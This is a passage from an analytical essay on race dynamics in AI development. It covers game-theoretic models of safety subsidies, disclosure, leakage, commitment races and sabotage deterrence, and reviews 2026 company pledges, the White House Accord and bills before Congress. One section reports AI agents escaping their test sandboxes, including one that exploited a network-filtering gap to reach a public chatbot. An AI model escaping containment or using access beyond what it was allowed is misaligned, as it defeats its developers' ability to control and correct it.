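where α is how strongly safety responds to the computing power spent on it, β is the same for performance, and θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster. If it halves its computing power for both purposes, that chance rises to about 83% when θ is 1.5 but falls to 77% when θ is 0.5. A chip tax therefore works if more powerful systems are much harder to make safe, and backfires if they aren't.

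Subsidies can also backfire, because a company can use cheap computing power for speed as well as safety. A small subsidy to one company may only intensify the competition. A very large one can bring the chance of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized company can be careful without losing the race. This assumes that the prize doesn't grow with performance. If it did, the company would still have a reason to hurry.

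In the version of the model where only the winner can cause a disaster, Jensen and colleagues find that a government should subsidize the most careful company if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but often should not if the difference between the two is small. When performance makes safety much harder, halving one company's costs can be worse than giving nobody a subsidy. They suggest giving a subsidy only if the company reaches a certain level of safety, which someone would have to check.

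### What rivals learn about each other

Many plans to slow the race begin by making developers disclose more. Armstrong and colleagues found that this could be dangerous, because a team that learns its rival is close may cut safety to get ahead. But in their model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a state's performance is k and its rival's is j, the state's chance of winning is

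1 / (1 + e^(−m(k − j)))

where m is how decisive a lead is. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning if m is 6, and a 95% chance if m is 30.

As before, performance is capability minus safety. When two states learn that they are equally capable, the best safety level for each is 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1 (full safety). With m at 6 and enmity at 0.9, this is 0.37, so the race has a 63% chance of ending in disaster. If they learn instead that one leads by 1 in capability, the leader chooses full safety. The laggard cuts its safety to about 0.3 but wins only 15% of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 10%.

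The effect of disclosure therefore depends on what it reveals. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, averaged over the possible gaps in their main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The effect also depends on enmity. If enmity were 0.2, as in the running example, two evenly matched rivals would take every precaution unless m was above 10.

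They expect races to become more decisive as developers understand the technology better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries published their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the US government was spending heavily. On this account, disclosure is most likely to calm a race before developers know which methods will work.

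Two Cold War cases illustrate the opposite effects that information about a rival can have. In 1957, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, hoping the United States would stop competing. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, sped up the space race by showing the United States that it was close behind and needed to hurry. Both cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and Cold War leaders had many other reasons to compete.

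### Penalizing speed in the wrong race

A penalty for speed can also backfire if a race is less dangerous, or longer, than the regulator thinks. Han, Pereira and colleagues study this in *To regulate or not* (2019) with an evolutionary model, in which companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns more instead of working out their best choice in advance.

In the main example, finishing the race takes 100 rounds of safe development. Safe development costs a company 1 per round, while unsafe development is free and 1.5 times as fast. Two companies share sales worth 4 per round, and the winner gets a prize of 10,000. A company that always develops unsafely risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The table gives average payoffs per round if nobody detects or punishes unsafe development.

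| Chance of a setback | Both safe (each) | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121.9 | 0.6 | 61.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 61.0 | 0.6 | 30.8 |
| 90% | 51 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 7.7 |

At 20%, the companies are in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone. They choose to be unsafe, and both earn more than if both were safe. At 60%, they are in the dilemma zone, where unsafe development takes over even though both would earn more if both were safe. At 90%, they are in the compliance zone, where safe development wins without help.

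When the prize is large compared with the sales in each round, the boundaries of the dilemma zone depend only on how much faster unsafe development is. If it is s times as fast as safe development, the zone runs from a risk of 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s), or from 33% to 78% here. A penalty that makes every company develop safely raises each company's payoff from 30.8 to 51 at a 60% risk, which is inside the zone, but lowers it from 61.6 to 51 at a 20% risk, which is below the zone.

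The right policy can reverse if the race is very long. Over a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to the average payoff per round. At a 40% risk, two unsafe companies each earn about 1.2 per round, while two safe ones each earn about 1. But a company that starts safe and then copies its rival does well against both kinds, so safe development spreads. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in this case. In a short race with the same risk, the regulator should discourage it.

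"Should" here means only that the companies would earn more. In the first row of the table, two unsafe companies together earn about 21 more per round than two safe ones. If their setbacks caused everyone else more than 21 of expected harm per round, safe development would be better for society. The zones still exist in short races when the competitors share the damage, but that calculation doesn't count harm to the public. A regulator worried about a catastrophe therefore can't use the innovation zone as a reason to leave developers alone.

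In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race in which safe companies can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down or reward safe ones by speeding them up, though doing either slows them down too. Punishment usually works better than reward in the dilemma zone. But if it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses unsafe development in the innovation zone, which rewards don't do. The researchers recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unknown, and strong penalties once the risk is clearly high.

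*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes another solution, which is to punish only companies that break a promise to be safe. A company that signs is safe if its rival signs too, and unsafe otherwise. At a 60% risk, a company that refuses to sign therefore gets 30.8 instead of 51, so it does better to sign. At a 20% risk, it gets 61.6 by refusing, so it refuses and nobody punishes it. The regulator doesn't need to know which zone the companies are in. But a company that openly refuses could still cause a disaster that harms others, so this solution suits private risks better than shared ones.

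People also respond to risk less neatly than these models predict. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a maximum risk of 60% fell in the dilemma zone and 90% in the compliance zone, yet participants were just as unsafe at 90% as at 60%. The researchers could fit an evolutionary model to these results only by assuming that players weakly favoured the more profitable strategies. The zone boundaries are therefore a poor guide to where a penalty would start to work.

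### Developers outside the rules

A rule that binds only some developers may move dangerous work to others. Economists call this leakage. If members of an agreement cut their dangerous work by 100 units and outsiders increase theirs by 30, the leakage rate is 30%. The agreement increases the total danger only if the outsiders' extra work adds more danger than the members' cuts remove. At a leakage rate of 30%, the outsiders' work would have to be more than 3.3 times as dangerous per unit as the members'.

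Climate policy gives some idea of how large leakage is when production can move abroad. Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford (2012) compared twelve economic models of emissions cuts made only by rich countries. In these models, increases elsewhere offset between 5% and 19% of the cut, with an average of 12%. Leakage might be higher in AI, because researchers and investors can move more easily than steelworks. An outsider could also take the lead in AI, which would matter much more than gaining a somewhat larger share of the steel market.

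Many developers could remain outside an attempt to slow the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also notes that regulating across national borders is hard. But starting a programme is much easier than reaching the frontier, so only a few of these programmes could replace a leading developer that slowed down.

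Restraint by the leader can also slow the outsiders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

Even so, some domestic rules in Gan's scenario make the leading country safer but the world more dangerous. Examples are a cap on the monthly risk a lab may run and a rule that lets labs use only older models for AI research. Both delay development mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems of its own. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly and don't have this effect. Better protection against theft and copying would also give the leader more time.

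*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions an assumption behind the argument about outsiders, that a country becomes more secure by racing ahead without safety measures. If the country's own AI is a serious danger to it, a larger lead over rivals may not be worth the extra risk. Leakage is then a reason to choose rules carefully and recruit more members, not to abandon rules.

### Rushing before the limit, and piling up chips during it

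An announced limit gives developers a reason to act before it takes effect. This has happened in other regulated industries. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners whose forests attract red-cockaded woodpeckers may lose the right to cut their trees. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina and found that owners near woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their timber, and cut it younger. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) found that American buyers rushed to buy heavy trucks just before stricter exhaust standards took effect in 2007.

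A ban on large training runs that starts next year would similarly encourage developers to begin their largest runs this year, using the safety techniques they already have. Truck sales fell after the rush, which suggests that buyers had mostly moved their purchases earlier, but a developer that trains a dangerous model a year early could cause a catastrophe before the ban begins. A government could reduce the rush by applying the ban from the day it is announced, or by also restricting the use of models trained before the ban took effect.

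A pause can become more fragile over time because developers may keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while development is paused. Under that assumption, the time a country would need to catch up with the frozen frontier after secretly restarting would fall from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later, leaving its rival less time to respond.

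In Gan's example, the two countries can afford enough monitoring to deter cheating only while this time is at least 6.9 months, so voluntary cooperation becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries also carry out verified safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation can't be sustained even at the start.

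These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, but the problem is general. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. If computing power doubled every six months during the pause, it would grow about 1,000-fold. In Gan's model, research from the same starting point would then go about 32 times as fast. Limiting the number of chips as well as their use would prevent this speedup.

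A pause also leaves existing models in use, so each month of delay adds exposure to them as well as time for safety research. Under the main assumptions in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month of safety research reduces the remaining danger by about 8%.

Suppose the remaining cumulative hazard is 0.5 and current models add 0.02 per month. Another month of delay is worthwhile if safety research removes about 0.04 in that time. If the research were only a quarter as productive, it would remove about 0.01, and the delay would increase the total hazard. Amodei argues that current models have made safety research much more productive, but nobody has measured how much hazard a month of it removes.

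This uncertainty makes it risky to promise both safety and a short delay. Gan considers a regulator that promises to cap the hazard at about 1% per month and to delay development by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The regulator would have to let the hazard exceed the cap or let a rival catch up.

### A pact that protects its members

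Companies can also profit from an agreement to slow down, so they may sign one even if it makes no one safer. In the Stackelberg example, the price is 120 minus the total quantity. When the two firms compete on equal terms, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If they agree to make only 30 each, citing safety, each earns 1,800. Their customers' gains fall from 3,200 to 1,800, so society loses 1,000 overall before counting any harm prevented. The agreement is worth having only if it prevents more than 1,000 of harm.

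An agreement to slow AI development could backfire if it limited safety features as well as capabilities. Carmakers have limited progress on a technology that protected the public in this way. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

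US courts are sceptical of agreements to limit competition, even when companies sincerely believe that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that the engineers could not overrule it. A court might reject an agreement between AI companies to slow down for the same reason. Fear of a lawsuit could prevent an agreement that would make people safer.

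Rules can protect incumbents even without a secret agreement. Han and colleagues note the concern that heavy regulation is harder for start-ups to bear and leaves a few large companies in control. If established developers could keep their existing models while newcomers needed a licence, companies would also have a reason to rush to establish themselves before the rules took effect.

Defenders of a pact can reply that fewer competitors may mean less danger, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in their model. Even a careful newcomer can intensify the race. A licence that is expensive because testing is expensive also differs from one that incumbents designed to be expensive.

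Government supervision could address much of the antitrust problem. A public authority could set the limit, allow any developer to join on the same terms, and forbid members to discuss prices or divide up customers. The companies might still lobby for a limit that suited them, but the authority could publish its reasons and change the limit if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected.

### Racing to make the first threat

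A developer may try to stop a rival by committing itself to carry out a threat. Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger in a 2019 online post and called it the commitment races problem. If whoever commits first can force the other to give way, each side wants to commit before it has thought carefully or learned what the other has done. Both may then be bound to incompatible demands.

The game of chicken from earlier shows how often this could happen. A lone racer gets 50 and its rival −140, while two racers get −180 each. Suppose each developer must decide whether to bind itself to racing before seeing the other's decision. If neither does, both hold back and get 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability 5/9, about 56%. Both are then bound to race 31% of the time, and each developer's average payoff is −78.

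Negotiations over a pause could fail in the same way. Suppose two countries agree to cap their total computing power, but each has publicly vowed to accept no less than 60% of the total. They can't both keep their word, even if each would prefer half to another year of racing. A contract that binds neither country until both have signed avoids this problem.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. A state that saw a rival trying this could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

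When the risk of catastrophe is 5% and B is holding back, A gets 50 by racing if nobody stops it. Suppose A loses 50 if B successfully sabotages its project. A is then better off holding back if the chance of this is above 50%. If B is certain to detect the project and has an 80% chance of stopping it, the threat of sabotage deters A. If B has only a 60% chance of detecting it, the chance of stopping it falls to 48%, and A races.

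A therefore has a strong reason to hide its project, and secrecy also makes an agreement harder to verify. B may respond by striking earlier and on weaker evidence. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, but sabotage has to come before the breakthrough, when nobody may know how close it is.

B's threat must also be believable. If A races, B can race too and get −45. If B instead holds back and tries to sabotage A, with an 80% chance of success, it gets −28 on average, minus whatever it loses when A retaliates. B would therefore prefer sabotage only if it expected to lose less than 17 from retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest ways to make the situation more stable, including clear rules about escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections.

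The threat of sabotage may also fail to restrain both sides. If B sabotages A's project and then races alone, B gets 50, so sabotage meant to prevent domination can also help a state achieve it. Root found that adding preemptive strikes made competition between the United States and China less stable. The Lowy Institute's objection in *Nuclear fallacy* also applies here, since a state that regards defeat as worse than catastrophe may race despite the threat.

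Deterrence could also fail by accident. Large data centres sometimes break down for ordinary reasons. During a crisis, a state that expected sabotage might mistake a breakdown for an attack and retaliate against a rival.

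## What have companies and governments tried, and did it change anyone's incentives?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and that it would work out the details case by case.

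An attempt to steer a race can change payoffs, information, the order of moves or commitments. An attempt that changes none of these affects only what people say. OpenAI's promise looks like a commitment, and a believable commitment could make a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader skips precautions because the runner-up might overtake it. If the runner-up were certain to drop out, the leader could take every precaution.

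Keeping the promise can leave the runner-up worse off. In the earlier example, where the leader would win 70% of the time and competition raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 5%, the runner-up gets −83 by racing and −116 by dropping out, so it loses 33 by keeping its word. The charter sets no penalty for breaking the promise. The loss is smaller if the runner-up likes the winner, but it disappears only if the runner-up values the leader's victory at about 5 instead of −100, which means it slightly prefers that victory to a world where nobody builds superintelligence.

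OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and close to success. In Cowen's account, Altman trusts neither Amodei nor Musk with very powerful AI. By September 2026, Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning the race, yet OpenAI was still competing with it. A rival can't rely on OpenAI's promise to stop competing, because OpenAI could continue without breaking it by judging that its conditions were unmet.

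In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. These terms suit a stag hunt, but the letter provided no inspectors, penalties or contract for the labs to sign.

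No leading lab announced a pause. In April, Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so OpenAI's own timetable may have brought it close to what the letter asked for. In May, Google said it was training Gemini. The letter made concern about AI more visible, but it gave no developer a new reason to expect the others to hold back.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Several frameworks contain clauses that depend on what other developers do:

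| Developer and date of framework | Condition | What the developer may or will do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | It may not adopt its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may weaken its own, but must announce this and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant | It will delay development |

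According to Time, Anthropic's clause replaced a stricter 2023 promise not to train more dangerous models until the company had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

A clause that lets a company loosen its safeguards if a rival does so first can support restraint, as the contract to copy a rival does. If B knows that A will relax its precautions as soon as B does, B gains less by relaxing first. A can also promise more than it otherwise would, because it won't have to stay careful while its rival wins the race. But the clause deters B only if B expects A to notice and respond, so it works best when both can check each other's safeguards.

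Without such checks, the same clause can lead companies to weaken their protections step by step. Suppose two companies each try to match the other's level of protection but underestimate it by 10%. One goes from 100 to 90, the other responds by going to 81, and the seventh cut takes protection below half its starting level, though neither company wanted this. With several rivals, the most careless one can start the decline, much as the player with the loosest restrictions sets the standard in Polborn's model.

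OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent this. If every developer had the same rule and judged the others correctly, the least protective one could never cite a rival to justify weakening its safeguards, so the decline would stop there. OpenAI also says it would weaken its safeguards only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Weakening them is easier to justify for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a weapon, a second model that does so may add little risk. But a second AI that could escape control adds to the danger from the first.

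Anthropic's clause, by contrast, calls for more caution when the company is ahead. It has no effect if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each believe that another of them is leading. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state with a large enough lead will often pause out of self-interest, so the clause may apply mostly when the company already has a reason to pause.

### The summer of 2026

The July 2026 employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for government help in building the tools for a slowdown but did not commit any company to anything. It did show that senior people at several AI companies supported the request. The 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement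 "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate.

That can matter in a stag hunt, where developers may race only because each underestimates how worried the other is. A public statement by senior staff on both sides makes that mistake less likely. But signing is easy, and staff at a company that planned to race could sign too. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

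An accident led to the first visible change in conduct. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which the company tests models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company stopped again in September, after more agents escaped despite the security upgrades it had made since the first incident.

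*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, describes the second case. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search for information used a gap in the sandbox's network filtering to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company then stopped training and evaluating its newest models, while ChatGPT stayed available. OpenAI decided to abandon the training run and start a new one, and said it might pause again in future.

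These pauses count against the idea that a developer will race no matter what. OpenAI stopped while its rivals were free to continue, and it later said this had come "at a real competitive cost". But it didn't need outsiders to steer it into stopping. The escapes gave OpenAI new information about its own systems, and another attack on outsiders could have brought lawsuits and government action against OpenAI in particular. A company has reason to avoid a risk that falls largely on itself, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

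A short pause for repairs also sets a lab back much less than a lasting slowdown does. In Gan's model, a one-month lead improves a lab's chance of the prize only slightly. Anthropic responded similarly to escapes of its own. According to 北京商报, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training.

### Four rivals agree

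On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

The essay's one immediate commitment was that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI could start without a new law or special antitrust permission. This is a small instance of the influence Amodei says a company can have by setting an example, although agreeing to outside evaluation is a much smaller sacrifice than agreeing to slow down.

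The terms agreed with evaluators also affect what rivals can learn. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended significantly on it, so Anthropic couldn't present a heavily edited assessment as complete.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), doubts that such monitoring is enough, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. In the terms used here, Anthropic had changed information but not payoffs, which could be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

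In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. But his explanation, that neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, fits a stag hunt at least as well. The companies' public statements don't show which it is, because a company that would exploit its rival's restraint also has good reason to talk about assurance.

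David Sacks, a Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, this would show that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". But a refusal would be weak evidence of that, because a sincere company that expected its rivals to race would also refuse.

AI stocks fell in the days after the essay, which gave companies a reason not to slow down. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public because it had too much safety work to do, a signal that costs the company more than a social media post. Karpf noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

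### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others use. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of controls and audits:

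- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The voluntary White House AI safety accord creates no new legal requirements, includes no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. The accord could at most make it more embarrassing to drop those.

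The outside audits could matter more, but the reports go to each company's own board. Directors may learn from them that their company is taking more risk than they thought, but rivals won't learn whether it is safe to slow down unless the companies share the reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use those meetings to make conditional pledges later. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and in Gan's analysis it leaves the labs' pace unchanged.

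The companies' other business that day continued as before. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a new personal assistant and other products that let AI act more independently, and was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. In a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

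### A speed limit and a capability limit

In November, Amodei turned his essay into an outline for legislation. He wants it to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and measures to pace the development of frontier models. The speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

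The effect of such a wait depends on how fast development would otherwise be. Suppose each generation of models now takes six months. If developers could do nothing useful while they waited, 90 days would stretch this to about nine months, so progress would be a third slower. If they could do most of the work with older models, the effect would be smaller. As AI speeds up research, the same wait slows progress more. If a generation took one month, the wait would stretch it to four.

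In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and opposes making compliance a defense against lawsuits. A federal law that replaced state laws and existing liability could leave developers with less to lose by racing than they have now.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed limits on capability instead of speed. Labs would agree on thresholds for how far AI may exceed people, and would pass each threshold only after showing that they had enough safeguards. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives the word that actually comes next a 25% chance on average has a perplexity of 4.

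OpenAI argued that careful labs would fall behind without shared rules. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it didn't propose where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Those details determine whether a limit changes incentives.

The proposal did come with information useful to rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just published the company's perplexity scores over time, although he acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks perplexity is a better measure than computing power. Much of the recent acceleration comes from using chips more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss.

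On December 4, Anthropic replied with its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that labs rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company making a move that somewhat disadvantaged it and a rival reciprocating. The exchange resembles Schelling's advice to break a large bargain into small steps. But the step was small, and each company learned how close its rival was. Armstrong and colleagues found that this kind of knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

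Kaplan also explained why perplexity would make a poor limit on its own. A lab first trains a model to predict text, then uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach it skills such as writing code. Perplexity measures only the result of the first stage. A lab that reached the limit could keep making its models more capable in the second stage, so labs would compete there instead of slowing down. Labs could also manipulate the score. Kaplan offered to work with other companies on better measures.

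### The bills before Congress

None of the 2026 agreements could fine a company for racing, but Congress could. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members had put forward three major proposals by early December, each of which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
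| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies, adds liability, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change incentives. It would make developers pay for some of the harm their models caused to others, let government evaluators tell whether developers were complying, and reduce the gain from racing by setting a common speed limit. It comes closest to the combination of penalties and inspections that made restraint an equilibrium in the earlier examples. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, giving developers time to rush.

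Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a stricter bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. None of the proposals has become law. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, and a bill would need either his signature or enough votes to override his veto. For now, the bills can influence developers only by changing what developers expect to happen. Berkowitz suggests that publicly supporting restraint may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it doesn't choose. If so, the threat of a law has already changed what companies say, and perhaps what they do.

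### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Sacks's test is not enough to assess his charge of regulatory capture. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everybody slowed down in proportion, today's leaders would stay ahead, and each could earn more from its current models before having to replace them. Karpf's observation that Anthropic is winning the race therefore supports part of the charge, though a developer could profit from a slowdown and still be sincerely worried about the danger.

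Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its details. If hosting evaluators and paying auditors cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, but a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by exempting small companies until their models reached a dangerous level of capability. A limit on the pace of development that applied only at the frontier would instead help newcomers catch up by slowing the leaders.

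Karpf reaches a different conclusion from Sacks. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argues that the public can't rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. On this view, the government should write rules, rather than leave the industry without any, because the companies have an interest in the outcome.

The plans also leave out developers in other countries. Berkowitz reports that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart in September. Amodei accepts that this limits what the democracies can do, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China. He therefore wants to keep restricting chip exports, which would allow more time for a slowdown.

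Amodei ranks the possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Common tests before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself would be harder still. So far the White House and China have taken a smaller step, agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help if one state mistakes a rival's accident for an attack, as described at the end of the last section.

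Chinese developers can take precautions without slowing down. In October, the lab Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model was still much more dangerous than the old one, though less dangerous than it would have been if the material had been left in.

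Open-weight developers also can't make the same promises as companies that keep their models private. OpenAI can promise to withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards if a rival does the same. An open-weight developer can promise to delay its next release, but it can't recall a model it has already released, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.

### Did anyone slow down?

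Release dates give little sign of a slowdown. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, two months after Amodei's essay, but the company must have made most of the decisions behind that model before the essay appeared. A release can also be late by the company's own schedule and still look prompt to outsiders, who don't know the schedule.

Spending hasn't visibly fallen either. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, or roughly $800 billion. But companies order chips and data centres long in advance, so this year's spending mostly reflects earlier plans. They could also use the chips for safety research or to serve customers, so development could slow while spending kept rising.

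On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). It estimates the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the tasks take skilled people. This length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

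The measurement shows that AI was still advancing very quickly in the autumn, but it can't show whether the September promises had an effect. Only ten weeks passed between Amodei's essay and METR's report. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by about 55% in ten weeks, or by about 24% if the promises had immediately halved the pace. METR's estimates for individual models have usually been too uncertain to distinguish between those two growth rates.

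These two paths would take about seven months to differ by a factor of two. Even then, METR's figures for public models would reflect research that developers had done some time before. Faster progress also wouldn't prove that the promises had failed, because AI could be making research more productive even while developers held back more than they otherwise would have.

The pauses at OpenAI are easier to interpret because the company gave its reasons at the time. They show that a frightening incident can make a developer stop for a while, but not that it would stop because a rival had promised to, or that it would accept a slowdown lasting years. To establish either, researchers would need to see a developer keep a promise when breaking it was profitable and no recent incident with its own systems had frightened it.

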